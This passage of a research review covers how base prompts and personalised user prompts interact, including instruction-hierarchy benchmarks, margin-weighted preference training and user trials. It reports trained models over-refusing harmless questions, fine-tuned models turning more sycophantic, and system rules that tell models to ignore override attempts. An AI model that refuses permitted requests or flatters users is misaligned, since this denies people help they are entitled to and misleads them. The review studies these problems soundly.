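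Their alternative divides the text into separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. The method has three steps:

1. The model attempts a task and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. A second call to the model looks at the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. A third call turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items, which ordinary software merges into the list.

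The language model never rewrites the whole list, so unedited items keep their exact wording. To limit growth, software compares items by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or only when the list no longer fits in the context window.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, the method outperformed strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance tasks. It also cut the time needed to update the text by 86.9%. These tests measured task success, not whether the growing advice made the model follow a fixed base prompt less reliably. The counts also need some sign of success, which is available when a program runs or fails but may be missing when a user gets a recipe with too much stirring and closes the app.

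### Four remedies and their costs

The most direct evidence for repetition concerns rules. One example is the 22.3-point gain in MMMT-IF. Newer work by Mittal (2026) tested rules about form alongside a demanding second task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Kutomanov reports that compliance fell by 2% to 21% under this load, and that compliance with all the rules at once fell sharply as rules accumulated. In many cases, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%. The recovery after each replacement in *SEQUOR* is consistent with this, although the rule there was new. McMillan recommends repeating a rule during a coding session for the same reason, but didn't test it.

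Repeating the rules is cheap. Assuming as before that text costs a tenth of the normal price after its first use, a conversation of 34,000 tokens over 50 turns, about the length of Gemini's in *SEQUOR*, costs as much to read as about 117,000 tokens at the normal price. Adding a 100-token reminder in every turn, and leaving the old ones in place, adds about 17,000, or 15%. However, repetition doesn't help if the set of rules is impossible to follow, and repeating an outdated rule makes it more harmful.

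Pruning removes text instead. In the simplest form, which *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with growing inputs, calls context editing, fixed rules delete parts of the history. The evidence for pruning depends on what the software removes. Outdated facts are the best candidates, since the agent in Bronsdon's example handled them badly. There is less reason to shorten a file of valid rules, since 25 lines worked no better than 500 in McMillan's test. However, McMillan cites an ETH Zurich study in which instruction files tended to lower coding agents' success and raised their running costs by over 20%. Deleting text saves tokens but requires deciding what is obsolete, and a model that decides this for the whole text at once may delete too much, as in the collapse to 122 tokens.

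Itemised updates preserve details but make the prompt longer. At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier, reading 18,282 tokens of advice costs 3.7 cents the first time and 0.4 cents when cached. Itemised updates suit caching well if new items go at the end, because the earlier text stays the same, whereas a complete rewrite usually changes the text near the start. To get this benefit, the software would have to keep the changing counts out of the prompt or put them last.

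Retrieval keeps most of the memory outside the prompt and fetches what seems relevant. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude store files and read them when needed, so a long task doesn't begin with everything loaded. Retrieval can be much cheaper. Over ten messages, loading a 20,000-token memory costs the same as 38,000 tokens at the ordinary price, even with caching. Fetching six 50-token entries for each message costs the same as 3,000 tokens, plus the cost of the searches.

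The search can miss the relevant entry. Lorica describes an agent system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but automatically selected only six entries before each task. The right rule was among those six in 40 of the 154 cases where it was available (26%).

Companies disagree about how much preparation retrieval needs. In Anthropic's test on 25 questions about company documents, Park reports that Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. The wiki did not clearly help on another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, and it takes extra computation to build and maintain. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) reports for the company Hatchery that agents searching their own raw logs beat specialised memory systems, and that reorganising the memory added nothing for strong models. Both companies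 were testing their own systems, and 25 questions are too few to settle the matter. A wiki seems most likely to help when the answer is spread across several documents.

Letting agents search past transcripts may also bring no benefit. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports none on software tasks when the agents already had other sources of context. The post gives no data, but the report is more credible because theahura had built a product on the belief that such searches help.

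Retrieval suits facts that matter only to some requests, such as last month's lentil recipes, but it is a poor way to supply anything that must apply every time. If a user of the cooking app has a peanut allergy, the search might retrieve that fact when the user asks for satay but not when they ask for a quick noodle dish. The allergy should be in the prompt for every message, along with the company's rule on allergens.

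## Experiments in which the two layers conflict

Suppose a company runs an assistant for health questions. Its base prompt requires a caution in every medical answer, and one user's custom instructions say "No disclaimers". When this user asks whether ibuprofen will help a sprained ankle, the model can respond in at least five ways:

- include the caution, as the company requires
- leave it out, as the user prefers
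- cut it to a few words, which satisfies the company and costs the user little
- point out that its instructions conflict, and then do any of the above
- refuse to answer, which neither the company nor the user wanted

The rankings that companies publish favour the caution but don't require it to be long. Most experiments, however, can't detect a compromise such as a short caution. They use pairs of rules that no single answer can satisfy, because that makes it easy to tell which rule the model followed. They also tend to put the lower-ranked rule in the user's message, so they provide only indirect evidence about custom instructions or a profile.

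### Contradictory rules about form

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. The system message contained one rule about the form of the answer, and the user's message contained the task and a conflicting rule. The six pairs of rules included English only or French only, all capitals or all lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. Each task was run with each pair twice, with the rules swapped between the messages the second time, which made 1,200 cases. A program checked the answers.

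An answer could follow only the system's rule, only the user's rule, or neither. The table shows how often the models followed a rule when nothing contradicted it, and how often they followed only the system's rule when the two rules conflicted. In the last column, the system message also told the model that it must always follow the rule.

| Model | Rule alone | Rule contradicted by the user | Contradicted, with added emphasis |
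|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

All six models could follow the rules, but none reliably gave the system message priority. The problem remained with longer and more realistic prompts, which raised Claude's score to 41.0% and lowered GPT-4o's to 35.8%.

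Some models seem to have given the user's rule priority over the system's. Among answers that followed exactly one rule, a model that ignored roles would follow the system's rule in half. Qwen did so in 14%, Claude in 24% and GPT-4o mini in 48%. Position may explain part of this, because the system's rule always came first and the user's rule was in the same message as the task. However, Geng and colleagues found that order mattered little in a related test with both rules in the user's message.

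Running each pair both ways round matters because models have habits. With both rules in the user's message and no ranking, Geng and colleagues measured a model's bias between rules A and B as

(R_A − R_B) / (R_A + R_B)

where R_A and R_B are the shares of answers that follow each rule. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 or −1 means that the model always chooses the same rule. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and avoiding a keyword to including it. On length they disagreed, with Qwen preferring short answers and Llama 8B long ones.

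A model that adds medical cautions by default may keep the caution in the opening example whatever the base prompt says, so it can appear to be following the base prompt when it isn't. To test which layer takes priority, the company would also have to try a base prompt that forbids cautions with a user who asks for them.

The models seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of answers, and Qwen least often, in 0.1%. When Llama 70B mentioned it, it still followed the user's rule more often than the system's (37.7% against 30.7%). GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12.0% of answers. In those answers it almost never followed the user's rule (0.7%), but about half of them followed neither rule. Failing to mention the conflict is itself a problem for someone with custom instructions, who would see a caution they had asked not to see and might conclude that the setting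 was broken.

### Company rules and newer models

Newer models do much better, at least with the kind of rules that companies write. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the security company HiddenLayer. In 499 scenarios, a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system message, such as staying on a topic, not recommending competitors or not using a certain tool. Programs checked what they could, and a judge model assessed the rest. The judge's pass or fail verdicts matched human labels on all 300 answers checked.

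On average, the models complied with the system message in 84.6% of conflicts. GPT-5.4 complied in 98.3%, Opus 4.6 in 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. In 299 scenarios with similar rules but compatible requests, the average was 96.6%, so the conflict itself lowered compliance by roughly 12 percentage points.

Much of the improvement since 2024 is probably real, but the two tests also count success differently. A refusal generally fails Geng and colleagues' test because it contains neither 300 words nor any French. A refusal can pass McCauley and colleagues' test if the rule is a prohibition. For example, a model that declined to discuss ankles would not break a rule against recommending drugs.

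Results also depended on the type of rule. Compliance averaged 93.8% for limits on topics and opinions but 71.0% for limits on which tools the model may use. Among the tool limits, models complied with a ban on one named tool in 89.5% of cases and a ban on all tools in 53.2%. The closest match to the medical caution is a rule against omitting required details from a record, which the models followed in 68.7% of conflicts. Rules that require the model to include something the user would rather skip may be among the harder ones to enforce.

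A company can improve compliance by reinforcing a rule in the prompt. On 99 scenarios that came in three versions, average compliance was 78.3% when the system message only stated the rule and 93.2% when it also reinforced the rule, for instance by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. The sentence "It does not change the rules in this section" in the cooking app's prompt is a similar reinforcement. A third version also prescribed the wording of a refusal, and average compliance fell to 85.0%, with DeepSeek V3.1's falling from 88.6% to 41.1%. But an answer to this version passed only if it both obeyed the rule and used the prescribed refusal, so the models may have broken the original rule no more often than before.

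Models were slightly less likely to follow a rule when the user's request conflicted with it only indirectly. In one scenario, the system message forbids the word "example" and the user asks what "e.g." means. Average compliance with the rule was 83.1% for such requests and 85.8% when the user openly challenged the rule, though the gap was larger for Grok 4.20, which dropped from 96.3% under open challenges to 86.3%. This matters for the personalised layer because users rarely write standing preferences to challenge a rule. The user who wrote "I use cups, not grams", for example, had probably never seen the company's rule.

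### Two authors in one message

In these tests, the conflicting rules had different roles, so the software could mark each one automatically. But when a base prompt and a user's custom instructions are in the same system message, they share a role marker. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that current training ranks whole messages and treats all instructions inside a message as equal. Yet even a short message can contain more than one instruction, such as "Translate to English; keep it concise".

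Ranking sentences by origin takes more work than ranking roles, because the software has to record where every sentence came from and keep that record when it rewrites the text. If a summarising model merges "vegetarian" from a survey with "no disclaimers" from a settings page, nobody can tell afterwards which words the user chose. Someone who prepares training data also has to decide whether two sentences conflict. "Give quantities in grams" and "I use cups" might be a contradiction, or a general rule and a permitted exception, and the wording doesn't show which.

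Zhang and colleagues put a numbered tag on each instruction and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflicted. Software assigned the numbers at random and shuffled the instructions, so an instruction's position did not indicate its rank. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to swapping the two layers. The benchmark has 853 tasks, half of them in programming, with up to 12 ranks. All the conflicts occur within a single message, and none is disguised. In a typical conflict, one instruction specifies an indent of two spaces and another specifies four.

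Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7% of tasks fully correct. GPT-5.4 reached 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. Because a task counts only if the whole response is correct, these rates understate how well the models handle any single comparison. On the programming tasks, where an average of six rules should prevail, GPT-5.4 got 60.9% right when it reasoned at length. If failures were independent, it would have followed each prevailing rule about 92% of the time. The tests that newer models seldom fail mostly involve one conflict at a time.

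Adding ranks and conflicts made the tasks harder even when the number of prevailing rules stayed the same. Between the easiest version (six ranks, no conflicts) and the hardest (twelve ranks, up to eleven conflicts), accuracy fell by 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.8 points for a small Qwen model. A prompt with instructions from only a company and a user needs two ranks, so the problem is more serious for products that combine text from many sources.

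The numbers used to rank instructions also affected the results, though only their order should have mattered. In another format, each instruction had a score, and the one with the higher score took priority. Switching to this format lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0. Changing the scores by up to three, without changing their order, reversed the verdict on 16.4% of GPT-5.4's answers. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a model that had fully learned the ranking would give the same answer for scores of 91 and 55 as for 89 and 57.

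Labels in ordinary words might establish priority better than system and user roles do. Geng and colleagues put both conflicting rules in the user's message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, or one to 90% of experts and the other to a minority. Among answers that followed exactly one rule, GPT-4o mini followed the CEO's in 70.0% and the majority's in 77.8%. Geng and colleagues conclude that social rank influences models more than system and user roles do, since the three models they tested gave the system message priority only 14% to 48% of the time.

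That comparison is misleading for two of the models, because 50% means that the label has no effect. Qwen's 54.0% for the CEO is close to no effect, and Claude's 32.4% would mean that it favoured the intern. Only the majority opinion clearly swayed all three models. A heading such as "Company rules, which take priority" may help, but a company would have to test it on its own model.

### A separate level for the user's settings

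Another option is to give the user's settings their own markers and train the model to recognise them. Bolliger and Jäger (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They rank five sources of text. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Source | Example in the health assistant |
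|---|---|---|
| 0 | Platform governance: fixed rules from the model's provider | Never reveal another person's medical data |
| 1 | The developer's system prompt | Add a caution to medical answers |
| 2 | Per-user configuration: preferences and permissions | No disclaimers |
| 3 | The user's message | "Will ibuprofen help my ankle?" |
| 4 | Data and tool outputs | A leaflet that the assistant has looked up |

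The first two levels correspond to the base prompt, and the third, the user's settings, corresponds to the personalised prompt. The five levels form ten pairs, and the model has to learn which level takes priority in each. Four of these pairs include the user's settings.

The ranking puts a user's settings above what the same user says in the conversation. This makes sense for a permission or a content filter that a parent has set, but less sense for a preference. If the settings include "no disclaimers" and the user then writes "tell me about the risks this time", a model that followed this ranking would leave the risks out. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, require inferred preferences to give way to an explicit request. So a low score on this pair isn't necessarily bad for users.

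Each level has one special token at its start and another at its end, and the answer has its own pair, making twelve new tokens. The model also uses the learned vectors of Wu and colleagues, one for each level, including the user's settings.

The model first learned what the markers mean from about 10,000 prompts, most of which had no conflict between levels. It was then trained on about 8,700 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Most of these pairs taught the ranking by preferring an answer that followed the higher level to one that followed the lower level. For conflicts between the developer and the user's settings, GPT-4o mini rewrote an answer once to fit the developer's rule and once to fit the user's. The other 2,000 pairs discouraged needless refusals of harmless requests that contain suspicious words. For "Forget about the history and just explain what Python is", for example,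 the preferred answer explains Python and the rejected answer refuses.

Bolliger and Jäger's evaluation used 458 conflicts and 994 controls. They made each control by replacing the lower-ranked instruction in a conflict with a compatible one and leaving the rest unchanged. In the health assistant example, "No disclaimers" might become "Please be brief". A model that has learned the ranking should answer both versions and include the caution in each, whereas one that has only learned to treat prompts with many levels as suspicious will refuse some of the controls. Filtering removed many conflicts but few controls, so over half of the controls have no matching conflict in the test.

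### A larger margin for more serious violations

Ordinary preference fine-tuning treats all violations as equally bad. Bolliger and Jäger subtract a margin δ inside the usual loss, so that the model has to separate some pairs of answers more than others:

−log σ( βΔ − δ(i, j) )

Here Δ is the difference between the two logarithms in the formula for direct preference optimisation. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, which follows the higher level i, and away from the rejected one, which follows the lower level j. The margin is

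δ(i, j) = α(j − i)(k − 1 − i)

where k is the number of levels and α sets the overall size. The factor j − i is the distance between the two levels. The factor k − 1 − i counts the levels below the one that should win, so the margin is larger when a more important instruction is at stake. With α = 0.3 and k = 5, the three pairs that matter most for personalisation have these margins:

| Conflict | Calculation | Margin |
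|---|---|---|
| Developer (1) against user's settings (2) | 0.3 × 1 × 3 | 0.9 |
| Platform (0) against user's settings (2) | 0.3 × 2 × 4 | 2.4 |
| User's settings (2) against user's message (3) | 0.3 × 1 × 2 | 0.6 |

The largest margin is 4.8, for conflicts between platform rules and tool outputs. The pairs that discourage refusals have a margin of 0, so they use the ordinary loss.

In theory, the margin trains the model towards a Δ of at least δ/β. With β = 0.1, that means 9, 24 and 6 for the three conflicts in the table. But Bolliger and Jäger note that well-trained models typically reach only one to five, so the margin probably works more as a weight than as a target. Each pair of answers pushes the model with a strength of σ(δ − βΔ). When Δ is 5, this strength is 0.38 for a pair without a margin, 0.60 for a conflict between the developer and the user's settings, and 0.87 for one between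 the platform and the user's settings. Training therefore continues to work on the more serious conflicts after it has mostly finished with the rest.

### Results for the user's settings

Bolliger and Jäger compared the full margin with ordinary preference fine-tuning (no margin) and with a simpler margin, α(j − i), that depends only on distance. An answer counts as correct if it satisfies the higher level and doesn't follow the lower one. The last row shows how many harmless controls each model refused.

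| Conflict | Untrained, with markers | Untrained, plain text | No margin | Distance only | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer against user's settings | 20.0% | 63.3% | 62.2% | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Platform against user's settings | 30.3% | 70.0% | 90.9% | 84.8% | 87.9% |
| User's settings against user's message | 17.0% | 30.0% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Average of all ten pairs | 24.5% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% | 83.8% |
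| Harmless controls refused | 4.4% | Not tested | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.7% |

The first column makes the gains look far too large. About half of the untrained model's replies to the conflicts were empty, probably because it had never seen the new markers. It answered almost normally when the scenarios were in plain text without markers, so the second column is a fairer baseline, although it uses only 30 scenarios per pair.

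Training with the full margin raised the developer's success rate against the user's settings from 63.3% (19 of 30 scenarios) to 77.8% (35 of 45), a difference that chance could explain. Training without a margin did not raise it. The evidence is better for platform rules, where every kind of training helped.

The full margin did best on average and on the conflict between the developer and the user's settings. Ordinary fine-tuning was ahead on the other two pairs in the table, by one scenario and two scenarios. Bolliger and Jäger trained each version only once, so another run might easily change the order.

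Even the best model failed to follow the company's rules in more than a fifth of the cases where they conflicted with a user's settings. That failure rate may be tolerable for a rule about grams, but the company would probably want a program to check that the medical caution is included.

Nothing in plain text shows who wrote what, but the untrained model still got 66.0% right, so it must have relied on the position or content of the rules. Another experiment suggests that content matters. Bolliger and Jäger merged the platform's rules, the developer's prompt and the user's settings into one block, as a product does when it puts them all in one system message, and trained the model with the distance-only margin. Even without markers separating them, the model sided with the platform against the user's settings in 81.8% of cases. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that platform rules are recognisable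 because they look like safety rules.

Without such a clue, the merged model sided with the developer against the user's settings in only 51.1% of cases. Bolliger and Jäger call this a collapse and attribute it to the missing level. But the model with five separate levels and the same kind of margin scored 48.9%, one scenario fewer out of 45. The merged model did clearly worse on plain text, scoring 56.7% on this pair against 76.7% for the five-level model. Nobody has tried merging with the full margin, so the benefit of a separate level for the user's settings remains uncertain.

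If content provides a clue, the medical caution may be safer in a shared system message than the rule on grams, because the caution looks like something a careful company would insist on, while a unit of measurement could be anyone's preference.

### Over-refusal

A model can avoid following the wrong instruction by refusing to do anything, so training that punishes violations can make it refuse too much. When Bolliger and Jäger removed the learned vectors for each level and kept only the special tokens, refusals of harmless control requests rose from 2.4% to 57.6%, while the average score on conflicts fell only from 71.9% to 67.7%. This version even had the best score on conflicts between the user's settings and the user's message (73.6%), so choosing a model by that score alone would select one that refuses more than half of harmless control requests.

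By the same test, the full margin looks fairly safe, with 5.7% of controls refused. It looks worse on an outside test, XSTest, which contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones.

| Model | Harmless questions answered fully | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| No margin | 41.2% | 99.0% |
| Distance only | 53.5% | 97.0% |
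| Full margin | 55.6% | 91.0% |
| Distance only, top three levels merged | 83.1% | 83.3% |

The model with the full margin refused or only partly answered 44.4% of the harmless questions. It did especially badly on questions about the privacy of fictional characters, such as how to see Marge Simpson's browsing history. There were only 25 of these, and it answered 8% of them, compared with 64% for the untrained model. The controls probably missed the problem because, unlike XSTest, they came from the same process as the training data.

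By the measures Gupta and Tanwisuth used for base prompts, the full margin mainly made the model more likely to refuse. Its criterion c fell from about 0 to −0.6. Its discriminability d′ went from about 1.8 to 1.5, so it became no better, and perhaps slightly worse, at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. XSTest contains no conflict between levels, so users would face more refusals even if their settings never contradicted the company's rules.

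This would affect a health assistant more than most products, because many ordinary medical questions mention overdoses, bleeding or poison. If a company trained its model to keep the caution in its answers, the model could end up answering fewer questions.

General ability otherwise changed little. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks that a judge model scores from 1 to 10, the full-margin model averaged 7.43 and the original Llama 7.36. The full-margin model did better on the opening tasks but worse on the follow-ups (6.55 against 6.84), such as rewriting a text under a new rule. Bolliger and Jäger suspect that the training makes a model stick to its first answer. The difference is small, but it could affect common requests such as shortening an answer.

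### Training towards a compromise

Other training methods change the task or the training signal. Zhang and colleagues describe IH-Challenge, a large training set for ranking instructions. Its basic tasks are easy, so a model that fails one probably does so because it followed the wrong instruction, not because the task was too hard. IH-Challenge is meant for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Preference fine-tuning uses answers prepared in advance, so it may never show the model the mistakes it tends to make. But in reinforcement learning, the model can discover any answer that earns a high score, including a refusal, unless the scoring rules it out.

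None of this rewards the short caution from the opening example. In Bolliger and Jäger's training data, one instruction overrides the other. Their evaluation marks an answer as wrong if it follows both the higher-level instruction and the lower-level one. That is reasonable for rules that exclude each other, such as French only and English only. But if a judge decided that "See a doctor if it swells" respected both the company's rule and the user's dislike of disclaimers, the evaluation would mark the best available answer as wrong.

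A company could instead treat its rule as a constraint and the user's preference as the goal. Training would then look for the answers that satisfy the user most, subject to

P(y follows r | b, u, h, x) ≥ 1 − ε

where r is the rule and ε is the failure rate that the company is willing to accept. A refusal would do badly because it doesn't satisfy the user, and a long warning would lose to a short one. The difficulty moves to the two scores. Something has to recognise a caution in any wording, and something else has to estimate how much this particular user minds it. If the second score came from ratings by people who dislike all cautions, training would push towards the shortest text that the first score still accepts, which might be too short to warn anyone.

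## Trials with real users

Most of the experiments described so far score a model's answers without asking users what they think of them. A compliance test can show that a model left out a pep talk, but not whether the user preferred the answer without one. To find out, researchers can show each person answers from several models side by side, which makes small differences in preference easier to detect. They can also give each person a single assistant for several days, which is closer to ordinary use and can reveal changes in attitudes and behaviour.

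### Four models side by side

The 530 people whom Kirk and colleagues invited back after two years made side-by-side comparisons. They were born in 52 countries, though nearly half lived in Britain or the United States. Each of them talked to four versions of Llama:

- a generic model, as Meta released it
- a model with a personalised prompt in its system prompt, which contained either demographic data or those data and a written user profile
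- a model fine-tuned on the pooled ratings that 1,500 people had given in 2023
- a model fine-tuned on the same ratings, with a soft prompt for each user

Participants didn't know which model was which, and software shuffled the models' positions on the screen. They wrote an opening message, chose their favourite of the four answers, and then talked to all four models in parallel for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked and rated the models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. They did this four times, once each for a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

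| Model | Share of first choices | Odds ratio, first choice | Odds ratio, ranked best | Rating (0–100), against generic | Weekly price, against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

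The odds ratios come from a standard model of choice, in which the probability of choosing answer j out of four is

P(j) = exp(β_j) / Σ_k exp(β_k)

With β set to 0 for the generic model, the odds ratio for answer j is exp(β_j). A ratio of 0.80 means participants chose the personalised prompt about four times for every five times they chose the generic model. In the table, all the differences from the generic model are statistically significant. The advantage of fine-tuning also held for conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the training data didn't cover.

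If the case for two layers is right, people who don't know which assistant is personalised should prefer the personalised one. They did when the personalisation was in the weights and a soft prompt, but not when it was in written text.

### Why the personalised prompt did worse

Length seems to explain most of the penalty. Opening answers averaged 262 characters from the model with the personalised prompt, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the fine-tuned models. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. By that estimate, the 44-character gap between the personalised prompt and the generic model would multiply the odds by 0.82, almost the whole observed effect. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the penalty in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

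This control estimates how people would judge answers of equal length. A company would want to know the effect of length too, because if a personalised prompt makes the model write less, the shorter answers are part of the prompt's effect. They may even show that the model was following its instructions. The prompt templates set a 50-word limit, which is roughly 300 characters. If that limit applied to all four models, the average answer with the personalised prompt stayed within it, the average answer from the fine-tuned models exceeded it, and participants preferred the fine-tuned models.

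Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a personalised prompt on either an 8-billion-parameter or a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the larger model's ratings were 6.0 points lower. A rough calculation from their regressions puts the smaller model with a personalised prompt about one point below the generic model, and the larger one about seven points below. The generic model was also the smaller Llama, so the one-point gap better measures the effect of the personalised text. The larger model's lower ratings are surprising, but it may have kept more strictly to the word limit.

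A richer profile made little difference. Once model size is taken into account, prompts with demographic data alone scored only 0.9 points below prompts that also included a written profile, a difference well within chance. A footnote in the paper gives a larger gap, with average ratings of 52 and 59 for the two kinds of prompt, but those figures match the worst and best combinations of prompt and model size.

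The profiles were two years old, but their age probably did little harm. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Fewer than half edited the text, and most of the edits were small.

Participants were also poor at recognising personalisation. They rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. The pooled model, which had no information about the individual, scored 5.5 points above the generic model, while the model with a description of the participant in its prompt scored 3.9 points below. In 79% of trials, the opening answer participants liked best was also the one they found most personal. People may therefore believe an assistant knows them simply because they like its answers.

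### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

The demographic prompt averaged 175 tokens and the prompt with a profile averaged 581, compared with ten for a soft prompt. The 38-fold difference in token use mentioned earlier comes from these figures. No version of the personalised prompt matched the fine-tuned model's ratings.

At the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier, the extra tokens cost about 74 cents per thousand messages, so prompting is less expensive than the ratio makes it look. Fine-tuning requires thousands of ratings, a training run and another run whenever the company changes models. It also requires access to the weights, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have. For many companies, only the personalised prompt will be practical.

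Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from the pooled ratings. Adding individual soft prompts raised the average rating by a further 1.5 points out of 100, a small but significant difference. The difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054), and the difference in top rankings could easily have been due to chance. However, when Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the individual model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

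Most people may want similar things from a chatbot, in which case a model trained on everyone's ratings already serves each of them fairly well. The pooled model may also have learned some individual preferences indirectly, because people with different tastes ask about different topics. The last 1.5 points may not come from personalisation, since the two models also had different training objectives. Giving some participants another person's soft prompt would have tested this.

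Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and Kirk and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait was associated with higher ratings, holding length constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
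| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products suggest that people liked the fine-tuned models more for being specific than for flattering them, though flattery also helped. These estimates are rough, because the ratings may reflect other qualities that go along with these traits. The training data and much of the evaluation came from quick judgements of single answers. If people reward agreement when rating answers, training on their ratings will make models more agreeable, and those models will score better on tests that use similar ratings. Kirk and colleagues cite other experiments in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to be considerate to others, but they did not measure this themselves.

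### Memories in more capable models

Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and simple prompts, and expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence on this. Its 87 participants extracted a profile and up to 100 recent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts and added notes on events of the past month. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with nine relevant memories and once without, and participants said which answer they preferred.

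| Condition | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Told to use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Told to use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, where relevant | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where relevant | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
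| Claude Opus 5, where relevant | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

With an ordinary instruction, memories gave no overall advantage, but their effect differed greatly between models. Participants tended to prefer Claude's and GPT's answers with memories and clearly preferred Gemini's without them. So the most capable models can do better with personal text than small Llama models did, but a company can't assume they will.

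Instructing the models to use memories whenever possible, instead of only when they clearly helped, lowered the share of users who preferred the personalised answer by almost nine percentage points, even though the memories came from the same source. A sentence such as "Use it to choose content and tone" in the cooking app may therefore affect users' satisfaction about as much as the facts that follow it.

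These percentages don't describe everyday use, because a judge model screened up to 100 pairs of answers per person and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to memory. Many of the discarded pairs would probably have been ties. The screening may also have favoured answers that overdid the personal references. Preferences were also fairly unstable. When ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of cases.

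### Five days of relationship advice

None of this shows what happens when someone uses a personalised assistant day after day. For *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

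- The control group talked to a model that kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory group's model received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which grew each day.
- The survey group's model received a user profile written by Gemini 3.1 Pro from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality, values and hobbies.

The researchers registered five questions and their analyses in advance. They corrected the results of these analyses for multiple testing, so that on average no more than about 5% of the significant ones should be false alarms. They treated all other results as exploratory and did not correct them. In the table, "no clear effect" means no significant difference from the control group.

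| Outcome | Status | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the model | Preregistered | No clear effect |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from the model | Preregistered | No clear effect |
| Self-reported depth of disclosure | Preregistered | No clear effect |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | Preregistered | No clear effect |
| Comfort asking human experts, relative to chatbots | Preregistered | Higher in the survey group |
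| Regret about sharing information | Preregistered | No clear effect |
| Finding the model competent, useful, appropriate or creepy | Exploratory | No clear effect |
| Willingness to take the model's advice on day one | Exploratory | Lower in both groups |
| Personal facts counted in users' messages | Exploratory | Rose faster in the memory group |
| Accepting plausible suggestions from the model | Exploratory | Higher in the memory group |
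| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Exploratory | Lower in both groups afterwards |

The mostly null results are informative because participants did notice the personalisation. Both personalised groups rated their model as knowing them much better than the control group rated theirs (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey, where d is the difference in standard deviations). But the researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect effects of d = 0.30 and ended up with about 330, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

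People in all groups ended the week more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. The gap for experts was smaller in the survey group, and this was the only significant preregistered difference between groups. The researchers suggest that a model which draws on a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser, but this explanation is speculative. The result also deserves a little less weight than the others because the researchers replaced the planned separate analyses with a joint one.

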